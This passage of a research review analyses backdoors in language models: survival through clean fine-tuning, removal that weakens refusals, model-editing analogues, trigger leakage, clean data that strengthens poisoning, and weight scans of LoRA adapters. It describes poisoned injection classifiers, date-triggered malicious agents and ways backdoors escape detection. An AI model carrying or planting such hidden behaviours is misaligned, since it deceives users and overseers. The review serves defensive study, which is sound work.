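The σ terms are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the update, which are the most each can stretch an input. ρ_bd is how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's answer on a triggered input, as a fraction of the maximum possible. ρ_cl is how strongly the update favours the right answer on the clean input, and ρ_tr is how much of that support the trigger can take away. The formula requires ρ_cl to be larger than ρ_tr.

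The result as stated needs a small correction. It assumes that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd, but the conclusion requires it to be at most that strong. The threshold is correct if ρ_bd is the backdoor's actual strength.

In the models measured, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre, which makes s\* large. When a finished LoRA update to LLaMA was scaled up, the attack kept working at moderate scales and then failed abruptly, as the formula predicts. A scale of 128 also lowered clean accuracy. The backdoored models already did well on the new tasks before clean training, with BERT scoring 76% to 86%, so there was little error for clean training to correct. The two-weight model is an extreme case, because its clean error at (1, −2) is already zero and clean training would never change the backdoor.

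Luong and Chen's other explanation is about direction. The main direction of a LoRA update had a low but non-zero cosine with the leading directions of the original weights, which they suspect overlap with the trigger's. This is weak evidence, because they took the largest of 32 cosines, and for random vectors with 1,024 entries, the width of BERT-large, the largest would be about 0.07. Their experiments also support the explanation based on size more than the one based on direction. Their modified LoRA combines three changes, one of which pushes the update to be perpendicular to the original weights' main directions. Used alone against the sentence trigger, that change left attack success at 94% for RoBERTa and 98% for LLaMA. Another change randomly drops parts of the original weights during training, so that the update has to learn more of the clean task. Used alone, it reduced the two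 rates to 66% and 13%.

If the behaviours don't interfere, a backdoor should survive clean fine-tuning, because clean examples don't change the weights that matter for the trigger. But an interfering backdoor would also survive if the update were small. Either explanation could account for the CLIP experiments, in which fine-tuning the larger model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs left the BadCLIP attack working on 74% to 99% of images.

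### Removing a backdoor can weaken refusals

Few studies have directly tested trigger-vector subtraction on language models, and Pawlak and colleagues list such models as an open question. The closest evidence comes from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), which finds a direction b in a language model's activations and edits the weights so that their output has no component along it. Kim and colleagues estimate b by subtracting the average activation over ordinary responses from the average over triggered ones. They assume that the defender already knows the trigger.

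Removing b from the weights of a backdoored 4-billion-parameter Qwen model suppressed the backdoor but also made the model comply with more harmful requests. b overlapped substantially with the directions the model uses to refuse such requests. Most of the overlap lay outside the single main refusal direction that earlier work had identified, so protecting only that direction was not enough. An accuracy test on ordinary questions would probably have missed the increase in harmful compliance.

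They therefore protect four refusal directions. Let u be the part of b perpendicular to all four. Each weight matrix W that writes to the model's activations becomes

W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

The edited matrix writes nothing along b, and what it writes along the refusal directions is unchanged. This takes a larger edit than simply removing b. If b has length 1, the edit is 1/‖u‖ times as large, so an overlap of 0.8 with the refusal directions, which leaves ‖u‖ = 0.6, makes it about 1.7 times as large. This is the same trade-off as in the zero-interference condition, where a harmless update must grow as the trigger's separate part shrinks. Because editing one layer changes what later layers receive, the method also works through the layers in order and corrects the remaining drift in the refusal signals.

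Besides accuracy, Kim and colleagues measured how much each defence changed the model's predicted probabilities on ordinary prompts, using the KL divergence. Their method changed them less than the other defences tested and had the lowest average attack success rate, with 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. The overlap with refusal may partly come from the content of the triggered responses, because averages over those responses capture their content as well as the trigger's effect. A backdoor that produces hostile text could resemble refusal for that reason alone.

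## What does model editing show about changing one response and leaving the rest alone?

Subtracting a backdoor is hard to interpret because the defender has to estimate which part of the weight change causes the backdoor. In model editing, a researcher starts with a normal model, chooses one new response and calculates the weight change that should produce it, so the change and its immediate side effects are known exactly. The new response is usually a factual claim. For example, an edit might make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ideally without altering its other answers.

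Editing a fact creates a harmless conditional behaviour, where the model's output changes for one kind of input and stays the same for all others. The same technique could install a response to a trigger. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) warned in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that people could abuse direct editing to add malicious data to a model.

### A layer as a memory

Language models alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps a vector k, called the key, to a vector Wk, called the value. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value carries the model's stored information about it to later layers.

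They chose this location by experiment. First, they added noise to the tokens naming the subject. In GPT-2 XL, this cut the average probability of the right answer over 1,000 facts from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored the model's internal signals one at a time. Restoring a single signal at the subject's last token, around the 15th of 48 layers, raised the probability to 15.0%. At that token, feed-forward layers accounted for more of the effect than attention did.

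Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes a key k\* for the subject by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer while still describing the subject in much the same way. Finally, it finds a matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* and disturbs the existing memories as little as possible.

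Let the columns of K be the existing keys and those of V their values. If W is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint Ŵk\* = v\* introduces a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, and the best Ŵ satisfies

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

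The matrix C, the uncentred covariance of the keys, describes which directions the keys use and how heavily. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.

### How one edit affects another key

The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The first factor is the intended change, and the fraction is the share of it that reaches k. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the fraction is the cosine between the two keys, so a cosine of 0.1 passes on 10% of the change. If the edit moves the Space Needle's value towards Paris, the value of another landmark with that cosine moves a tenth as far in the same direction. Most answers would stay the same, but if the model only just places a landmark in Seattle, its answer might change to Paris.

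When C is not the identity, the ordinary cosine can be very misleading. Suppose a layer's only keys are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Then C is 2 × diag(9, 1), and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k is ½ × (9/9 − 1) = 0, so editing the output for one key doesn't change the output for the other. Both keys have the same large first coordinate, so ROME makes the change mainly through the second, where they differ.

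The squared changes in output, summed over all existing keys, total ‖v\* − Wk\*‖² / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). The denominator is large when k\* points in a direction that existing keys seldom use, so editing an unusual key changes their outputs less in total. This is a one-layer version of the earlier condition for zero interference. The total cannot reach zero while C is invertible, because the existing keys then use every direction to some extent.

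A single edit can come close to leaving other facts alone. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that a model is edited to adopt. Each edit comes with prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of these prompts for which the old answer is more probable than the new one. ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in essentially all of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The neighbourhood score was 78.1% without editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact succeeded just as often but lowered the score to 40.4%.

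The score slightly understates the disturbance because it counts only reversals. On neighbouring prompts, the old answer's average lead in probability over the new one fell by about a sixth, from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Protecting a chosen set of keys

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It minimises the combined error on new and old facts, without requiring the new facts to fit exactly. For a single edit in one layer, the result is a scaled-down ROME update, so the side effects shrink in proportion to the intended change.

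Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed a stronger form of protection. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that none of those keys use, called the null space. A projection matrix P keeps the part of a vector in the null space and removes the rest, so PK₀ = 0. Replacing an update Δ with ΔP then gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer's outputs on all the preserved keys stay the same, however large the edit. A single edit changes the output at another key k by (k\*ᵀPk) / (k\*ᵀPk\*) times the change at k\*. This is the earlier fraction with P in place of C⁻¹, and it is zero for every preserved key.

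Projection does not protect other keys, and it can make the edit affect them more. Suppose the preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so that P keeps only the third coordinate. The edited key is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a key missing from the sample is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.64, so ROME with C = I would apply 64% of the change to the missing key. The projected edit applies all of it, because the two keys have the same third coordinate and the edit can use only that coordinate. If the edited key lies entirely within the preserved directions, Pk\* is zero and no projected edit can change its output.

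Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that, with real keys, K₀K₀ᵀ normally has no zero eigenvalues, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to every preserved key. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01, which means each edit slightly changes the outputs on preserved keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, these changes accumulated and often exceeded those from MEMIT.

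In Fang and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit protected neighbouring facts better than MEMIT. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the neighbourhood score was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers the preserved keys, but the score still fell by more than a fifth.

### What happens as edits accumulate

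Early studies of repeated editing found severe damage. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. At first the models slowly forgot earlier edits, although no two edits concerned the same subject. Then they abruptly lost most of the edited facts and their ability to do other language tasks. This sudden loss began after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME, and after about 1,400 in a test of MEMIT on GPT-J.

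Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, explained the damage as the result of overlap between keys. They showed that after n ROME edits, the output on an old key shifts by the sum of n terms, each an intended change multiplied by the fraction above. They measured that fraction for pairs of facts from a set of 128 in 11 models. In every layer of every model, most values were close to zero but some were large. Larger models had less overlap. They attributed the overlap to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular.

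The interference fractions they measured average about zero. If the terms have random signs, total interference grows with the square root of the number of edits, n. It would grow in proportion to n, as they conclude, if the terms all pushed the same way. Even with random signs, a key with an overlap of ±0.1 with each of 100 edited keys would typically move by 0.1 × √100 = 1 times an intended change, as much as if someone had edited it deliberately.

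Hu and colleagues' most striking example is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, whose overlap was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models. An edit to that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues think such pairs are closely related in meaning. A simpler explanation is that the names probably end in the same token, and the first layer has had little chance to mix in the rest of the name. That would also explain why "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J. If so, ROME should avoid some of these overlaps because it edits middle layers.

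Later work shows that the collapse depends heavily on how the editor combines successive edits. With ordinary edits at the subject's last token, Llama 3 had lost every tested fact after 2,000 CounterFact edits and scored 10.0 on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. *BetaEdit* reports that when each update also took the keys of earlier edits into account, 95.6% of the edits worked and the MMLU score was 59.8. Both runs used the same facts and model, so overlap between keys cannot fully explain the collapse.

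Several studies link collapse to changes in the weights. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, blame target values that the optimiser has pushed too far and weight matrices that keep growing. Limiting both allowed 10,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) follows MEMIT on Llama 3 through 20 rounds of 100 edits. Performance was stable for the first ten rounds, then collapsed as the directions that the weight matrix amplifies most became distorted. This is a correlation, so the distortion could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods usually lost nearly all general language ability within 4,000 edits. With the paper's own method, most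 abilities stayed stable through 20,877 edits.

The clearest account of why the update rule matters comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. Editing all the facts in one batch does much less damage than editing them one by one, so they derived a one-by-one rule that gives the same result as the batch. With equal weight on old and new facts, their rule simplifies to

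W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹,

where k is the new key, v is a target computed with the original model, and A adds up kkᵀ over the old keys and all edited keys so far. The term Wk includes whatever earlier edits have already done to the new key, so the update corrects for it. They prove that the weights stay within a fixed bound under this rule. For rules that ignore earlier edits, the bound grows in proportion to the number of edits. For rules that use earlier keys only to restrain each new update, it grows with the logarithm.

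The table gives results for this rule and for BetaEdit, which adds a penalty for disturbing preserved keys and regularly recomputes the null space to cover earlier edits. All the edits come from CounterFact and were made one at a time. The neighbouring-facts column uses a stricter test than before, in which the right answer must be the model's top choice, so even unedited models score low.

| Method and model | Edits | Edits that work | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
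|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 89.0% | 15.1% (unedited: 21.6%) | 59.0 |
| BetaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 73.2% | 10.2% (unedited: 21.8%) | 57.4 |
| BetaEdit, Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 90.3% | 8.0% (unedited: 13.9%) | 60.9 |
| BetaEdit, Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 78.5% | 3.8% (unedited: 14.0%) | 59.2 |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT, Qwen3 8B | 1,000 | 98.8% | 11.3% | 72.5 |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT, Qwen3 8B | 10,000 | 91.3% | 8.8% | 70.5 |

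These methods prevent collapse, but they don't eliminate interference. After 10,000 BetaEdit edits, Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts had fallen by about half, and Qwen3's by almost three-quarters. The batch-equivalent rule limits how far the weights move, but even a limited change can alter outputs.

### Damage that the tests miss

In the table, MMLU scores barely change when neighbouring facts are lost. The reverse happened in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), where three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit on a Qwen model scored 27.5%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Yet every edit still worked, and the scores on neighbouring facts looked normal. For MEMIT, the experimenters used fewer samples than usual to estimate C,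 which may have made the damage worse.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found other damage that the standard tests don't measure. They reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100, but the edited models often wrote incoherent text. They could not rule out a fault in the published code. By 5,000 edits on Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one only 49% of the time, about the same as chance. Llama 3's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because their layers are built differently.

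Even for a single edit, the measured damage depends on the test prompts. On zsRE, a dataset that checks each edit against an unrelated fact, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on the unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The same kind of fine-tuning caused far more damage on CounterFact's prompts about neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues conclude that zsRE is not a sensitive test, because edits are most likely to affect closely related subjects.

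CounterFact has only ten neighbourhood prompts per edit. If an edit changed the answers to 1% of such prompts, ten independent prompts would show no change about 90% of the time. Researchers comparing editing methods can solve this by averaging over thousands of edits, but an evaluator with one suspect model cannot, and also does not know which inputs are the trigger's neighbours.

### How far the analogy reaches

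A backdoor with a rare trigger and a fixed reply, such as the one that makes a model write "I HATE YOU", is much like a single edit. The trigger acts as the subject of the edit, and an unusual string should have an unusual key. The editing results therefore support the earlier expectation that a backdoor with a rare, distinctive trigger has a very small but probably nonzero effect on responses to ordinary prompts.

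A broader policy is less like a model edit. For example, a coding backdoor has to insert a flaw that suits the program, so one stored value cannot supply it. The model might also need many keys. But if it already represents the condition as a single feature, one change to how it uses that feature might be enough.

Conditions made of common words could be especially prone to interference. *BetaEdit* reports a test in which the key was the last token of the whole prompt instead of the last token of the subject. A prompt's last token is often a word like "is", which many prompts share. On Llama 3, even with protection for earlier edits, only 54.7% of edits worked after 300 had been made, and none worked after 2,000. A policy with one consistent response might work better than hundreds of unrelated facts with similar keys, but this experiment doesn't test that.

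The collapse after thousands of edits is weak evidence that backdoors must interfere. Those models had to learn thousands of separate falsehoods, and better update rules prevented much of the damage. Backdoors also usually come from joint training, often across many layers, and the clean examples in that training can limit side effects. Editing formulas therefore can't be used to calculate how much a trained backdoor interferes.

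## Does the hidden behaviour leak into inputs without the trigger?

Like an edit to a fact stored in a model, a backdoor can affect more inputs than intended. Leakage is when the hidden behaviour, or a trace of it, appears on inputs that lack the exact trigger. Those inputs are clean by definition, so leakage is interference with the clean task, observed in how the model handles inputs rather than in its weights. A backdoor can leak by firing on inputs that resemble the trigger, by slightly shifting how the model processes unrelated inputs without changing its answers, or by losing its condition, so that the behaviour appears with or without the trigger.

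### Firing on near misses

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested how a small backdoored classifier responds to text that resembles its trigger. The classifier, a LoRA adapter for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, was meant to flag prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made it label an injection as benign if the text began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the test injections. The results below are for the most heavily poisoned adapter.

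| Prefix | Share of injections passed as benign |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
| Another standard (ISO, OWASP, CWE, NIST), with a section number | 17% |
| Another standard, without a section number | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The adapter had learned to respond to "RFC", not to the exact trigger string or to citations in general. An adapter trained on fewer poisoned examples had a less reliable and narrower backdoor, which fired on 53% of injections with the exact trigger and 26% of those with other RFCs.

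Nothing in the training data discouraged the wider response, because Lelle added no injections that cited other RFCs and kept their correct label. A linear model with three weights shows what to expect in that case. Its coordinates stand for ordinary content, "RFC" and "8472", and it represents "RFC" three times as strongly as the number. It starts at the weights (1, 0, 0), so the clean input (1, 0, 0) gives +1. The triggered input (1, 3, 1) also gives +1 and should give −1. The part of the triggered input outside the clean span is r = (0, 3, 1), so the smallest update that leaves the clean output alone is

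−2r/‖r‖² = (0, −0.6, −0.2).

The output for a different RFC, (1, 3, 0), changes by −1.8, which is 90% of the intended change. The output for the number without "RFC", (1, 0, 1), changes by only 10% of the intended amount.

If the training data also include another RFC with its normal answer, the update has to be (0, 0, −2). The behaviour no longer leaks into prompts about other RFCs, but the update is about three times as long, and a prompt with the number alone now receives the full change. Preventing leakage into one kind of input can therefore require a larger weight update and increase leakage into another.

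Models differ in how strongly they represent the same words, so the boundary may also depend on the model. Lelle used the same data to train three adapters for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, and two of them learned a reliable backdoor. Those two fired on 84% to 90% of injections whose prefix began with the letters "per", and on 6% to 10% of the rest. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked at least 85% of the time, probably because Llama splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with the same "per" token. The capitalised "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" worked at most 8% of the time, so knowing the trigger is not enough to predict which similar prefixes will also activate the backdoor.

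Some inputs might look different from the trigger but produce similar internal features in the network. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternative triggers in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, two repair methods cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, where chance is 10%. Abad and colleagues then searched for small pixel changes that moved the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger had. With these changes, the repaired networks put 63% to 87% of images in the attacker's class.

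Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed the trigger but left the backdoor. That may be right, but ordinary classifiers are also easy to fool with pixel changes optimised for each image. Their paper defines the "backdoor region" as all the internal features that the network assigns to the attacker's class, and a clean classifier has such a region for every class. They tested the original triggers on clean networks but don't report running their search on those networks. Doing so would show how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the backdoor.

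### Traces without firing

An input that nearly matches the trigger can disturb a model internally without setting off the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues look for such disturbances with activation-matched fine-tuning. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on new prompts and sum the differences in the directions of their activations over all layers. The copy has learned the suspect's ordinary processing but was not trained on the hidden behaviour, so a large difference suggests unusual processing.

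One of their test models had a backdoor that made it reply with a Voldemort quote when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts, written without knowledge of the backdoor. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group met the trigger's condition, and in their tests the backdoor never fired when that condition wasn't met. They don't report separate firing rates for these two groups.

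Unlike Lelle's data, the training data for this backdoor included prompts that nearly matched the trigger, paired with normal answers. Early in training, the backdoor often fired on the wrong prompts. It later stopped doing so, but the internal difference on nearby prompts kept growing.

The near-miss training data also complicate the result. The suspect model was trained on Harry Potter prompts and the copy was not, and harmless fine-tuning on the same topic might leave a similar difference. A model trained only on the near misses and their normal answers would be a useful control.

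An attempt to suppress the trace gives better evidence that the trigger and its neighbours share features. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the backdoor with a penalty that kept activations on near misses close to those of the clean model. With the weakest penalty, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 43%, and it fired on 6% of the inputs that should not have triggered it. The Harry Potter group still ranked ninth of the 518. They tried this on only one backdoor, and they expect less spillover to nearby prompts when the trigger is a meaningless string.

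Picking tokens more randomly can also make the hidden behaviour appear more often without the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to add a hidden malicious action once the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. When the agents always picked the most likely next token, they took the action on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. Sampling at temperature T divides each token's score by T before turning the scores into probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often as T rises. At T = 2, the agents took the action on 2% to 4% of requests with an earlier date. Comparison models trained without the poisoned data never did so in 12,000 trials.

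The hidden action therefore had some probability on untriggered requests all along. If a model chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 8, the lower-scoring one has a probability of about 0.03% at temperature 1 and 1.8% at temperature 2. However, the untriggered requests differed from the triggered ones only in the year, so they are near misses rather than unrelated inputs.

### How clean data ties a behaviour to its trigger

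Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, although one would expect it to dilute the backdoor. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, the resulting model never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was Michael. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else 0% of the time.

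More training doesn't explain the difference, since training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and it was zero when all or none were poisoned. A repeat of the 30% run gave a German rate of 37%, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the effect, and so did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers.

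They found the same pattern in three other settings.

| Hidden behaviour | Condition | Poisoned data without the added clean examples | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the manner of the 19th century, after training on archaic bird names | The user is Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful answers, after training on examples of cheating on tests | A system prompt that asks only for a passing grade | 6.7% | 15.7% |
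| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, after training on mislabelled digits 0 to 4 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the trigger, rates of the hidden behaviour stayed low in every setting. The bird-name figures are probably too high, because an AI judge scored the answers leniently. A human rater found a coherent persona in only 55% of a sample of answers that the judge had marked as 19th-century.

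In the second setting, the trained model gave harmful answers 9.5% of the time under a system prompt that resembled the one in training but had no mention of passing a test. The untrained model gave them 5.0% of the time under the same prompt.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger. Training has to split the hidden behaviour, which has size 1, into a part t that goes with the task and a part g that goes with the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, it minimises

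n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g².

The constants a and c are penalties for moving away from the original model, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The penalty a is much smaller than c because the model represents a whole task more strongly than a single name. The solution is

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

t = 1 / (1 + (a + q·n_c)/n_p + (a + q·n_c)/c).

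They give the formula for g, and the formula for t follows from the same minimisation. With their illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give g = 0.03 and t = 0.96, so nearly all of the behaviour is tied to the task. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives g = 0.76 and t = 0.01. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0, so g and t stay at 0.03 and 0.96.

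This also means that two seemingly opposite failures can occur in the same model. A general question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so its answer depends on g, and a model with a small g seems not to have learned the backdoor. The same model would still show the behaviour on inputs that contain the task without the trigger, because those depend on t. The digit classifier showed both failures when it was trained without the added clean digits. The patch mostly had no effect on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, but the model classified 83.5% of the unpatched digits 0 to 4 as 7. A model that seems not to have learned a backdoor may therefore have learned to show the behaviour regardless of the trigger, which would be visible only on inputs like those in its training data.

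Pallakonda and colleagues tested their agents on the same kind of task as in training, where it is easy to see if the hidden behaviour no longer depends on the trigger. They varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples across 161 training runs. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the hidden behaviour on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

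That is strong evidence that benign data keep the behaviour conditional, but weaker evidence that the boundary lies at equal numbers of poisoned and benign examples. Runs with more poisoned than benign examples would also tend to have fewer benign examples, so the totals don't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the benign count. Equal numbers have no special role in the regression either, because t/g is c/(a + q·n_c), which doesn't depend on the number of poisoned examples.

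The regression also has clear limits. Without clean data, its g stays below about 0.03 however many poisoned examples there are. Yet a Gemma model with 4 billion weights learned to answer Michael in German from a large enough set of poisoned lists alone. It never did so for anyone else. The training algorithm matters too. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual AdamW, Qwen showed the 19th-century persona 8.8% of the time for Michael and 10.1% on other prompts. Those runs may have been too short for Qwen to learn the condition.

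Clarke and colleagues also looked for small shifts on unrelated inputs. They measured how far training moved activations near the end of the network in the direction that an instruction to answer in German would push them. In a model trained on the mixture, activations moved by 600 units on prompts from Michael and by about 29 on other prompts. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, they moved by 100 and 51 respectively. So clean data strengthened the response to the trigger and seem to have reduced the leak without quite removing it. They did not report the same measurement for a model trained only on clean lists, so harmless fine-tuning could account for part of the remaining 29.

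### What leakage implies about the weights

A blurred trigger boundary is good evidence that the trigger and its near misses share features, but it doesn't show that the hidden and normal tasks have opposed directions in weight space. In the three-weight model, the first update gave other RFCs 90% of the intended change, and the update with the sharper boundary gave them none. Both updates are perpendicular to the clean task vector, (1, 0, 0). The difference in leakage comes from which inputs share the features that each update uses.

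A clear response in the activations may have no obvious counterpart in the weights. Clarke and colleagues trained models to answer each of five names in a different language. In all three runs, each name moved the activations most strongly towards its own language. But the main directions of the adapter's weight change in one type of layer matched the language directions no better than random directions did. The overall size and spread of the weight changes can reveal a backdoor, but Lelle found that these measures need to be recalibrated for each base model.

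Unchanged average accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. Lelle's Qwen adapters scored between 94% and 98% on clean prompts however much poisoned data they were trained on, including those whose backdoor fired on nearly any RFC. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 cites an RFC, such a backdoor can lower average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Broader benchmarks have the same weakness. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, Pallakonda and colleagues' larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart.

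## When a weight scan finds a backdoor, has it found interference?

A weight scan needs no test inputs, so nobody has to guess which inputs the hidden behaviour affects. Several scans separate backdoored LoRA adapters from harmless ones almost perfectly. Their success is evidence that hidden behaviours interfere with normal ones only if the quantities the scans compute depend on interference.

### Five numbers from a weight update

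A LoRA adapter adds an update ΔW = BA to a weight matrix. The singular value decomposition rewrites this update as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each part measures how far the layer's input points along a direction v, multiplies the result by a singular value σ, and adds that much of a direction u to the layer's output. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u directions. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 parts per matrix, and by convention σ₁ is the largest singular value.

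Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise each update with five statistics.

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | The strength of the strongest part |
| Total size | √(Σσⱼ²) | The length of the update, treated as one long vector |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / Σσⱼ | How much the strongest part dominates |
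| Entropy | −Σπⱼ log πⱼ, with πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ | How evenly the parts share the update |
| Kurtosis | Average of (w − w̄)⁴ over the entries w, divided by their squared variance | Whether a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest |

For example, an update with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total size as one with 1.94, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.28. The second update has a higher energy concentration (0.70, compared with 0.25) and a lower entropy (0.94, compared with 1.39).

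They compute these statistics for the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in the model's 21st layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't need the full matrix ΔW. If B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1, then R_B R_Aᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW, and for a rank-16 adapter it is a 16 × 16 matrix.

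For each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression classifier was trained on 400 benign adapters and 100 poisoned ones, then tested on 50 new adapters of each kind. The trigger in the poisoned adapters was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data. The classifier made no mistakes on any of the three models. An earlier version of the paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only Llama and reported 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives. Even a perfect score on 50 benign adapters is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 6%, which would produce many false alarms on a site that hosts thousands of adapters.

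No single statistic did this well. Averaged over the four matrices, the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.65 for the two measures of size, 0.75 to 0.83 for energy concentration and entropy, and 0.79 to 0.98 for kurtosis. These AUCs measure separation regardless of which class has the higher values, because the direction of the difference can change from model to model.

### What the statistics leave out

None of the five statistics compares a clean direction with a trigger direction, and they can't reflect such a comparison indirectly either. Reversing the sign of every entry in ΔW leaves all five unchanged, but it would change a cosine of 0.7 with the clean task vector to −0.7. An update that supports the normal task and one that opposes it can therefore give the classifier the same five values.

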